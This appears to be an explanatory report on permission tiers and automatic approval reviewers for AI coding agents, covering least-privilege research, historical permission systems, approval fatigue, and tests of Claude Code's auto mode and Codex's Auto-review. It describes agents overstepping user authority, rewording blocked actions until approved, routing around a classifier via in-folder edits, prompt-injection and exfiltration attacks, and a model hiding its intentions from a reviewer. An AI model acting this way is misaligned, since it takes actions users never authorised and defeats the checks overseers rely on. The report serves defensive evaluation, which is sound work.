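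Christodorescu and colleagues spell out such a policy for their example of commenting on an issue in a project tracker. The agent may open that issue and write in its comment box, but can't access anything else in the tracker or the user's browser session. Unlike a phone app, an agent has no fixed set of tasks for which a developer could declare permissions in advance, and no fixed code against which others could check the declaration.

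A follow-up request makes this harder. The operator can clear the agent's context and compute a new policy, which is secure but throws away what the agent has learned. If the operator keeps the context, text planted by an attacker could influence the new permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues list predicting policies from ordinary-language requests as an unsolved research problem. Saltzer and Schroeder had already observed that protection becomes much more complex when running programs can request changes to their permissions.

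*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines least privilege formally. Each request has a minimal set of actions, *T*, that would fulfil it, and an agent exceeds its privileges if it takes any action τ outside that set (τ ∉ *T*). Applying this definition requires knowing *T*. Ji and colleagues call the set "oracle-defined", meaning that the definition assumes a perfect source of the answer, and acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance.

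Their own system, SEAgent, therefore gives each agent, tool and database fixed security labels instead of trying to compute *T*. It then tracks how information flows between these components and applies rules that allow an action, block it or ask the user. In tests on two sets of simulated attacks, the attack success rate was 0%. In separate tests of ordinary work, it completed about as many tasks as an agent with no protection.

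Ji and colleagues also tested IsolateGPT, an earlier system that comes closer to per-task permissions. One model plans the task from the user's request and hands each part to a separate, isolated tool. Task success fell by up to 34%, and in tasks with several tools the system wrongly flagged up to 20% of cases. False alarms like these would drive a user to a looser tier. Ji and colleagues developed a rival system, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

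SEAgent's perfect score also has a limited scope. Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted supplier and that agents exceed their privileges only when an outsider prompts them to. The score is good evidence about prompt injection and related attacks in those tests. It does not show that fixed labels would stop an overeager agent that oversteps on its own, because the second assumption excludes such agents.

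Zhang and colleagues propose AgentSandbox, a design that creates a temporary agent for each task. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile and never contacts outside services. A filter gives the temporary agent only the information its task needs, and the temporary agent deals with the outside world. The system discards the temporary agent when the task ends, so an attacker who has taken control of it loses that control. Zhang and colleagues report that the design kept agents useful and substantially reduced privacy risks, though they describe it as a conceptual framework rather than a finished product.

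It is hard to decide who should write the policy. Users know what they want but would have to specify permissions repeatedly, while vendors can write careful rules but don't know the task. In AgentSandbox, software writes the policy and revises it based on how tasks turn out, balancing success against privacy. This saves users work, but the policy can only be as good as the privacy measure used to revise it. The software that writes the policy also becomes a large, complicated part of the security system, which goes against economy of mechanism, the principle that security mechanisms should be small and simple.

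Website operators could help limit what agents do on their sites. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use a browser. It uses information from a site's developers to apply rules to the requests that the browser sends to the site, because a rule about clicks and keystrokes would mean very little. There is still no automatic way to choose the right rules for each task.

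A sensible compromise is to let per-task permissions narrow a fixed tier but never widen it. If the software misjudges a task, the agent may be blocked unnecessarily or keep some access it doesn't need, but it can't exceed the tier. AgentSandbox has a similar safeguard, a firewall with fixed rules that the learning process can't change. The compromise still needs a well-chosen tier as the upper limit.

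### What official guidance recommends

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies support graded access, but they advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Within those limits, they recommend starting with little access and autonomy, then extending or reducing both based on continuous evaluation. The NSA, one of the American co-authors, also highlights incremental deployment.

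These grades are stages in one agent's deployment, not options for a user to choose from, so the agent gets more access only when its results justify it. This should reduce drift, but it doesn't remove the testing burden. The agencies recommend evaluating agents at different levels of autonomy, and under changes in model, tools and access to resources such as web search. They also warn that if a system checks authority only at startup, an attacker can exploit an old approval, and that an incomplete or outdated allow-list can give an agent more access than anyone intended. For wider security design, they refer organisations to guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, on "zero trust", which means checking each request instead of trusting it because of where it came from.

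The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a co-author of that guidance, published its own interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned or unintended actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice. According to SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*, the NCSC wants organisations to assess how much autonomy a system needs and not to rely solely on built-in safeguards. For higher-risk uses, it recommends a secure sandbox with restricted access. Discussing a related AISI incident report, ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, says organisations should restrict their agents' access to the open internet.

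IMDA separates what an agent can do from how freely it can decide, a distinction similar to the one between access and approval in earlier sections. It distinguishes agents confined to a sandbox from those that can reach internal systems or outside services, and read access from write access. It prefers access controls to instructions in a prompt, and recommends limiting permissions by time or session, with a defined way to request more. Its rule of thumb is that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have. IMDA also notes that today's authorisation systems mostly use fixed permissions, while agents in complex settings need permissions that change with the task.

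One of its case studies shows how an organisation can limit the work that many tiers create. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency. The lowest levels get a quick review, the middle ones need an impact assessment, and the higher ones go to the company's technical architects and, where appropriate, to testing. MSD won't enable the higher levels of autonomy until it has software that enforces policy while agents run. Matching the review to the level concentrates effort where mistakes would do the most harm, but it also gives teams a reason to describe an agent as less autonomous than it is.

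The five countries' agencies advise keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but IMDA treats access to sensitive data as one factor in a risk assessment and leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. In another of IMDA's case studies, a private bank's agents read clients' tax submissions and draft reports on the source of their wealth, which staff must check and approve. An organisation that followed the agencies' advice would struggle to justify that system, even with its narrow permissions and human approval.

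## What earlier permission systems show about middle tiers

Since the 1960s, designers of computer systems have been choosing whether to offer two levels of access or several, and some recorded why people ignored the middle tiers. These cases show what made people use or avoid middle tiers, but they are too few to show how often such tiers fail.

### Processor rings

An operating system's kernel needs full control of memory and devices, and ordinary programs should not have it. Many early computers therefore had two modes, one for the system and one for users. Multics, a shared computer system that MIT helped build, extended the two modes to eight "rings".

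Schroeder and Saltzer describe the rings in *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* (1972). Ring 0 had the most access, and each ring after it had the same access as the one before it, or less. A program could move to a more privileged ring only by entering at fixed points called gates, so the code behind the gate controlled what happened next.

| Ring | Intended use |
|---|---|
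| 0 | The core of the system, including access control |
| 1 | Other system functions, such as accounting |
| 2–3 | Users' own protected software, such as a program that logs every request to a sensitive database |
| 4 | Ordinary user programs |
| 5 | Programs under test, or borrowed from someone the user doesn't trust |
| 6–7 | Programs with no direct access to system functions, such as student work awaiting automatic grading |

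At first, Multics used only three rings, two for the system and one for users, and for a while its developers merged the two system rings. By 1971, people were only beginning to use more than two in one computation. Schroeder and Saltzer attribute this limited use to the overhead of crossing between rings, which software had to handle because the first Multics computer had little hardware support for them.

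Crossing between rings added overhead, so programmers avoided it by moving extra code into more privileged rings. In the software that ran typewriter terminals, only two functions needed protection, but the whole package ran in ring 0, the most privileged ring. Schroeder and Saltzer expected people to use more rings once new hardware made a crossing as simple as an ordinary call.

Intel's 80286 processor later offered four rings in hardware. Ring 1 was meant to give device drivers more access than applications, but not full control of the machine. Mainstream operating systems still settled on two rings, partly for portability. Microsoft's *Why is kernel32.dll running in user mode and not kernel mode* (2023) explains that Windows NT had to run on other companies' processors, most of which had only two privilege levels. OS/2 did use three rings, with ring 2 for code that needed direct access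 to input and output ports.

The other reason was how the processor protects memory. It can divide memory into segments, which distinguish all four rings, or into small blocks called pages. Intel's *System Virtual Machines* (2005) explains that pages distinguish only "user" from "supervisor". Rings 0, 1 and 2 all count as supervisor. Modern systems rely on pages, so a faulty driver in ring 1 could still overwrite the kernel's memory. The driver would be unable to run some instructions, but that offers little protection when it has access to the kernel's memory.

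An agent's permission tier has the same weakness if the underlying software can't distinguish it from a looser one. Madatha's five tiers, for example, depend on products that vary widely in how strictly they enforce limits.

Virtualisation eventually added a privilege level. A hypervisor, the program that runs several operating systems on one machine, has to control all of them, but each guest system is written to run in ring 0. Early hypervisors therefore moved the guest's kernel to ring 1 or ring 3. This finally gave ring 1 a use, though not for guests running in the processor's 64-bit mode.

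Intel then added a separate distinction between "root" operation, for the hypervisor, and "non-root" operation, for guests. Oracle's *Details About Hardware Virtualization* explains that a guest's kernel can run in ring 0 of non-root operation. The hypervisor still handles the kernel's attempts to use devices. Intel added this distinction even though two rings were unused, because those rings couldn't serve the same purpose. The new boundary surrounds a whole operating system, much as a virtual machine can surround an agent that has full access inside it.

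Intel has since proposed removing rings 1 and 2, which it called "unused by modern software", as part of a simpler processor design. It dropped the design after feedback from other companies. The proposal included many other changes, so its failure doesn't show that anyone needed the two rings.

### Java's Security Manager

The history of the programming language Java is a closer match for permission profiles, because its designers tried both a simple sandbox and detailed policies. Java 1.0 could run applets, small programs that a web browser downloaded. Its Security Manager denied applets access to resources such as files and the network, but let programs already on the machine do anything.

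Signed applets came next. The Security Manager could treat a signed applet as trusted, which gave it the same access as a local program. Signing moved applets from one tier to the other without creating a tier between them.

Java 1.2 introduced fine-grained policies. All code started without access, and users could grant particular permissions to code from particular sources. OpenJDK's *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from the project that develops Java, explains why it later gave up on this system. Few people ever wrote policies, for several reasons:

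- **A policy had to be complete.** A developer who wanted to limit an application to reading one folder also had to list every other permission it needed, such as writing files. The system had no way to express "everything except this".
- **Permissions spread.** The Security Manager checked all the code that had led to a request. If an application used a library to read a file, both normally needed permission, even if the application had no other reason to read files.
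- **Checks were slow.** Java left the Security Manager off by default for programs started from the command line.

A developer could write extra code to stop permissions from spreading, but it was easier to grant a library every permission. OpenJDK also found that some permissions allowed a series of safe operations whose overall effect should have required a more powerful permission. Willison's three ingredients of data theft raise a similar problem, since each may be acceptable alone.

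Java's Security Manager took a lot of work to maintain, though few applications used it. Mullan and Buckley (2024) report in *JEP 486* that over 1,000 methods (individual operations) in Java's libraries had to check permissions, and over 1,200 had to raise their own privileges so that they would work for callers with few permissions. The maintainers had to review every change to these methods. In Mullan and Buckley's experience, most applications that enabled the Security Manager granted all permissions to their code anyway.

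OpenJDK marked the Security Manager for removal in Java 17, and the resulting warnings prompted hardly any discussion. Java 24 made the Security Manager impossible to enable. A non-working version of its interface remains so that older software can still run, but the maintainers plan to remove the interface too.

Microsoft's .NET platform had a similar system, Code Access Security, which granted permissions based on where code came from. OpenJDK cites the end of support for it in .NET as evidence that the industry was abandoning this approach. Microsoft now directs developers to boundaries outside the program, such as containers and separate user accounts.

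OpenJDK had an interest in the outcome because it had to do the upkeep. In *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, Firmstone objected to the removal on grounds of least privilege. Mullan and Buckley still want people to restrict Java programs, but with containers, hypervisors and the operating system, which can also block network access and are easier to learn. Java's experience is therefore much stronger evidence against detailed permissions inside a program than against sandboxes.

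Codex's permission profiles avoid some of Java's problems because they apply to whole commands and can exclude one folder without listing everything else. But a user still has to work out which folders and domains a task needs, and full access remains the easiest choice.

### Android's permission lists

Android required ordinary phone users to make the kind of detailed decisions that Java's policies had required of developers. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, such as reading contacts and sending text messages. Before installing an app, users saw the permissions it requested and could either accept them all or cancel.

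In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people used these lists. They surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 others in person. Each survey respondent answered multiple-choice questions about three of 11 permission warnings. In the interviews, participants installed an app on their own phones while the researchers watched. The researchers did not say that they studied security, because participants might then have paid more attention to the warnings.

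| Measure | Online survey | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at permissions during an installation | 17.5%, by their own account | 17%, as observed |
| Did not know that the page listed permissions | Not measured | 42% |
| Understood permissions | 21% of answers fully correct | 39% of descriptions correct on average |
| Had ever rejected an app because of permissions | 57% said so | 20% gave details |

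The interview sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share who looked at permissions is wide, from 5% to 37%. The close match with the survey makes the result more credible. The gap in the last row suggests that people overstate their caution when nobody asks for details.

Only eight of 302 respondents answered all three of their quiz questions correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones. Just over half of the answers included at least one correct choice, so many people partly understood the warnings.

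Users who partly understood permissions often still couldn't work out what an app could do. When Felt and colleagues asked each of the 25 interview participants whether an app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge, only nine answered correctly. To know that an app can't do something, a user has to know which permission would allow it and notice that it is missing. Hardly anyone can do that with 134 permissions. A tier called "restricted" creates the same difficulty if its description lists only what the agent may do.

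Familiarity made some people less careful. Three participants said they had stopped reading permissions, and earlier research had found that about 90% of apps triggered a warning. Felt and colleagues recommended hiding low-risk permissions and describing risks instead of technical resources. They advised against letting users grant permissions one by one until users understood permissions better.

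The researchers were unsure when apps should ask for permission. A list shown at installation doesn't tell the user which feature needs each permission, but other studies had found that people dismiss security prompts that interrupt a task. Android 6.0, released in 2015, introduced prompts that interrupt. Apps written for it ask for sensitive permissions while they are running, and users can refuse one without rejecting the whole app. Android grants many low-risk permissions automatically. Later versions also let users allow some kinds of access only once, or only while they are using the app.

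Asking for permission at the time of use makes the reason clearer. For example, a camera request makes sense to someone who has just tried to take a photo. But this approach depends on people reading the prompt each time, and agent users can tire of prompts too.

### Laboratory biosafety levels

Graded levels have lasted in laboratories that handle microbes. The US system has four biosafety levels, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health define in a shared manual. Level 1 is for microbes not known to cause disease in healthy adults, and level 4 is for dangerous microbes that often have no vaccine or treatment. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below.

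Laboratories routinely use the middle biosafety levels. Many hospital laboratories work at level 2, and researchers who grow tuberculosis bacteria generally need level 3. The level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe, so staff can do some tests on a tuberculosis patient's sample at level 2.

This system differs from Java's policies and Android's lists in several ways. The hazard largely determines the level, and researchers can't choose a lower one just because the precautions are inconvenient. A biosafety committee or officer commonly reviews the work. Staff train for the level they work at, and inspectors check the rooms and procedures, whereas a phone user installing an app has no training and nobody checks the decision.

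These safeguards take a lot of resources. Their survival shows that institutions can keep people using several levels, but not that the levels prevent every accident. Dayos's scheme for IT requests applies the same idea with fewer resources.

### Which lessons apply to agents

The processor rings suggest that a designer should check what can enforce a middle tier before adding it. A tier with a domain list, for example, works only on platforms that can apply the list to all of the agent's code. On other platforms the tier, like ring 1, has its own name but provides little separation.

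Java's history supports the earlier premise that people abandon controls that are too hard to use. Developers who found policies unworkable often granted every permission. In the exposure formula, *q* represents this kind of move, but OpenJDK gives no rate that could replace the invented value. With a small set of ready-made tiers, most users wouldn't have to write a policy. Experience with Android suggests that those tiers should be safe even if nobody reads their descriptions.

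The low adoption of Java's Security Manager is a poor guide to demand for agent sandboxes. The Security Manager lost much of its purpose when browsers stopped running applets. Agents routinely read text and install code from strangers, so their operators have a lasting reason to confine them. Java developers also lacked tools to work out which permissions a program needed. A model could draft a policy for an agent's task, but Christodorescu and colleagues' warning applies, because text planted by an attacker could influence the draft.

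The biosafety approach is harder to apply to agents because an agent's task changes from one request to the next, while a committee can review a laboratory procedure once and expect it to stay much the same. Felt and colleagues could suggest that a few experts protect everyone else by writing reviews of Android apps, because an app requests the same permissions from all its users. An expert who reviews one agent session learns little about the next, even if the same person is using the same agent.

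An operator could instead base the tier on the data and tools in a session, which usually change less often than the user's requests. For example, a session with access to payroll records could have a short list of allowed domains regardless of what the user asks. If the user wants a broad web search, the agent would have to do it in a new session without the records or any text from the old one.

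## Who approves an action in the middle tier

An agent in a middle tier eventually tries something outside the tier's limits. The parser agent, for example, might need a package from a registry that its sandbox blocks. The product can refuse the request or send it to a person or an automatic reviewer for approval.

Refusal is the most predictable response. A fixed rule gives the same answer however many requests come in, and text planted on a web page can't create an exception. But the bug may stay unfixed, and a user who runs into too many refusals may move the task to full access, which *q* represented in the worked example. A person can judge whether the package makes sense for the project, if that person is available and reads the prompt. An automatic reviewer can answer within seconds at any hour, but it is a model, so it makes mistakes and attackers can try to mislead it.

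NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* describes manual approval as the most common way to manage the risk of prompt injection. NVIDIA also warns that people may get used to approval prompts and approve risky actions without reviewing them.

### Approval fatigue

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published that August, gave a figure of 97%. Anthropic sees this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts after answering many of them. The rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they engage with some questions, though they may reject a plan just because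 they prefer a different approach.

Many prompts also give people little to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review played a part in 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of these, actions ran with automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, and a few involved both. A command that runs a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the most common prompts in real products are also the least informative, since they show a raw command on a single line.

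Users often write rules to stop the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run by an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python script can do nearly anything. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules, so the share of users with such a broad rule could be from about 24% to 48%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

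OpenAI found similar habits among Codex users. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users in the company's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex without restrictions.

For many users, the realistic alternative to an automatic reviewer is no review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust in the agent. A product that turned past approvals into permanent permissions would therefore be relying on weak evidence of what the user wants.

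### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode is meant mainly for people who would otherwise bypass the prompts. As Anthropic explains, Claude Code checks each tool call in up to three steps:

1. It compares the call with a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and with the user's own allow-rules. Calls that match run immediately. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let any code run, and they apply again when the user leaves the mode.
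2. It lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because the developer can review those changes through version control.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, which acts as the automatic reviewer. This includes shell commands, web requests, connected services and file changes outside the project.

The classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. Only actions that it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons before deciding. In Anthropic's March tests, the second stage removed most false alarms but also let through more of the dangerous actions.

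| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real tool calls by staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The classifier checks the action against more than 20 block rules, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. The block rules cover actions such as destroying data, weakening security and skipping a required review. In the parser task, the exceptions would let the agent install a package that the project already lists as a dependency, and push changes to its working branch. By August, Anthropic had put exfiltration in a category that the classifier should never approve, so a user who wants to send code to an outside site has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

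The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removed tool output because an attacker's text would arrive there. The classifier can usually judge an action without tool output. Sending passwords to an unknown address, for example, goes against the user's request whatever prompted the agent to do it. But if the agent uses a detail the user never gave, such as the name of a job to cancel, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

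Claude Code has since restored some of the classifier's context in a controlled form. The classifier now receives information on whether a code repository is public and whether a command could discard unsaved work. A separate check scans tool output for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads the output.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three consecutive blocks, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the run is unattended, it ends instead.

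The number of attempts needs a limit because an agent could keep rewording the same dangerous action to get it approved. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of 20 would succeed 98% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because the classifier's input includes the earlier calls, but repeated attempts would still improve the agent's chances.

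### Testing people and the classifier on the same commands

For its August article, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study, and they answered approval prompts as they worked in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic compared these answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

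People stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89.0%. The classifier blocked 800 that people approved, while people refused six that the classifier allowed. These figures are enough to fill in the rest of the table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

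If either a person or the classifier could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier alone, and the person would have to answer a prompt for every action the classifier allowed, nearly all of them harmless. People refused six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%. This was a lower rate than for the commands as a whole, so the ones the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

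Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. That is a high rate for a security barrier, even if it is much lower than the average tester's.

The testers also refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. People who click through quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they may make up more of the later group, which could explain part of the drop.

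*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewers who tire, with no human subjects, to show that asking about more actions can make an agent less safe. Anthropic's figures roughly illustrate how this could happen. Suppose people refuse 5% of dangerous commands when a product asks about every command, and 17% of the dangerous commands they are shown when it asks only about a selection. The selective product then stops more dangerous commands if its prompts cover more than about 29% of them (5 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.29). Even if its prompts covered all of them, people would approve 83%.

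Anthropic paid for this study of its own product. The testers weren't working on their own code, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The choice of commands may also have favoured the classifier, because a clearly dangerous command dropped into an unrelated session is easier to recognise as unwanted than an overeager action that follows from the user's request. The classifier missed more when it was tested on real overeager actions.

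People can do much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Yan compared three designs:

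| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed 10 of the 18 actions to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules that the participant set in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and numbered at most 18, and over a third of the actions were unwanted. Developers instead see many prompts, with terse commands and few real dangers. Together, the two studies suggest that the 13.6% result depends heavily on how products present approval prompts and is not a fixed limit on human judgement.

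Yan's results also complicate the case for asking less often. Participants who saw 10 prompts blocked no more than those who saw 18, although neither group had long to get tired. Rules set in advance did worst because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. The study is a single-author preprint, and Yan recruited some of the advance-rules group separately, so assignment to groups was not fully random.

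### Evidence from real sessions and planned attacks

The 17% miss rate in the March tests comes from overeager actions in real sessions, so it may be a better guide to everyday risk than the 89% in the tester study. It is based on only 52 cases, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed changes doesn't give permission to overwrite their history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed the benefits.

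Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how much harm occurred and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

This comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, so the rates are little evidence about sessions in general. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the overall rate of serious harm would be the same in both modes. Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did.

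Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. After Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% includes attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the rate for new attacks could be somewhat higher.

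Trajectory Labs, another company that Anthropic commissioned, tested prompt injection with 72 attack scenarios. It ran each scenario 10 times, for a total of 720 attempts for each combination of model and mode. The comparison included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex.

| Model | Mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, on average | Bypass | 0.09% |
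| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex full access | 19.03% |

The first row is weak evidence about auto mode because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even in bypass mode. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode almost nothing to stop. Codex's reviewer had more attacks to stop, and it cut successful attacks by 69%. Both results support using a model that resists injection, but only the Codex result provides much evidence for the value of a reviewer.

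The test also covered only 72 scenarios, and running the same scenario ten times doesn't test ten different attacks. If the 72 were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with up to about 4% of attacks working. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so it didn't test the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

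### What independent tests found

Less than three weeks after Anthropic published its figures, Rehberger, an outside researcher, reported attacks that worked against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attacks succeeded in three of five runs in two setups and four of five in a third. The samples are small and the attacks were chosen because they work, so these results can't give a general success rate. They do show that the zero success rate in the commissioned test doesn't hold for an attacker who designs an attack around the product.

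Auto mode also does much worse when requests are vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left out details such as exactly which items to change. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authority. The classifier did not check 36.8% of all the actions because they were edits inside the project folder. The agent often used such edits to get the same result as a command the classifier would have checked. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

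Ji and colleagues made the requests ambiguous on purpose, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested the version available in April, before the improvements that followed Apollo's attacks. But a better classifier wouldn't close the gap in coverage, because the design of the second step keeps some actions from reaching the classifier.

Another weakness is that a command's text may not reveal what it does. A standard build command might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on the project's build file. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly damaged files. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% for the same agent without any approval system. On 682 more varied tasks, the figures were 14.8% with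 auto mode and 19.7% without an approval system. These results support Willison's worry about malicious packages.

Wu and colleagues propose a reviewer called Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox before deciding whether to keep the result. It records what the command changed, which sensitive files it read and which addresses it tried to contact. A model then compares those effects with the user's request, and Caper undoes the command if the model rejects it. When Caper replaced the classifier inside Claude Code, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-damage tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the varied tasks. Caper rarely blocked identical commands that ran a harmless version of the tool.

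Wu and colleagues tested their own system, and they used other companies' models for both the agent and auto mode's classifier. Their figures are therefore better evidence about what a reviewer needs to see than about how Claude Code performs in normal use. Caper can undo only what happens inside the sandbox. It can't retrieve data that has already left, so it must block outbound traffic while it tests a command.

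### Codex reviews only what leaves the sandbox

Codex's automatic reviewer, Auto-review, starts from a closed sandbox. Actions within the sandbox's file and network limits run without review. When the agent needs to cross those limits, a second agent decides in place of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it leaves the limits unchanged.

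Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Of the other 720, the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the same work would have interrupted people 720 times.

The reviewer's 99% approval rate is higher than the 97% for people using Claude Code. A high approval rate can therefore come from fatigue or from requests that are nearly all harmless, and only a test with known dangerous actions can show which. On OpenAI's synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions. It also denied 99.3% of injected actions in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when the test included other categories, such as destructive deletions. Trębacz and colleagues say many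 of the extra actions it allowed weren't serious enough to block.

Codex's reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does, including tool output and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts. This should help it work out where a detail came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to text from an attacker. Anthropic found that giving its own classifier this kind of extra input made it worse at catching overeager actions, though that result may not apply to a different model with different instructions.

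OpenAI stops the agent's current turn after three consecutive denials, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer checks it again. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises adding narrow exceptions to the sandbox and avoiding broad rules for programs such as Python.

The reviewer can't catch harm inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, and that their testers sometimes misled the reviewer. Claude Code relies even more on its classifier when the operating-system sandbox is off, as it is by default. When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended running it in an isolated environment.

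### Which actions should still go to a person

NVIDIA's security testers put much less trust in automatic reviewers. They report in *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* that they could routinely get past defences that rely on a model's judgement, and they advise using fixed controls first. NVIDIA recommends asking a person every time an action would break the sandbox's default limits, rather than letting one approval cover later actions, because an attacker could exploit a permission the user gave for a good reason.

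This advice seems to conflict with the evidence on fatigue, since asking every time produces more prompts. NVIDIA's answer is to limit how many actions need approval. The agent can read and write freely in its project folder, except for configuration files, and a narrow list allows routine exceptions. A company-wide list blocks the most sensitive files, even if a user approves access. Any remaining actions go to a person for approval, which should happen infrequently.

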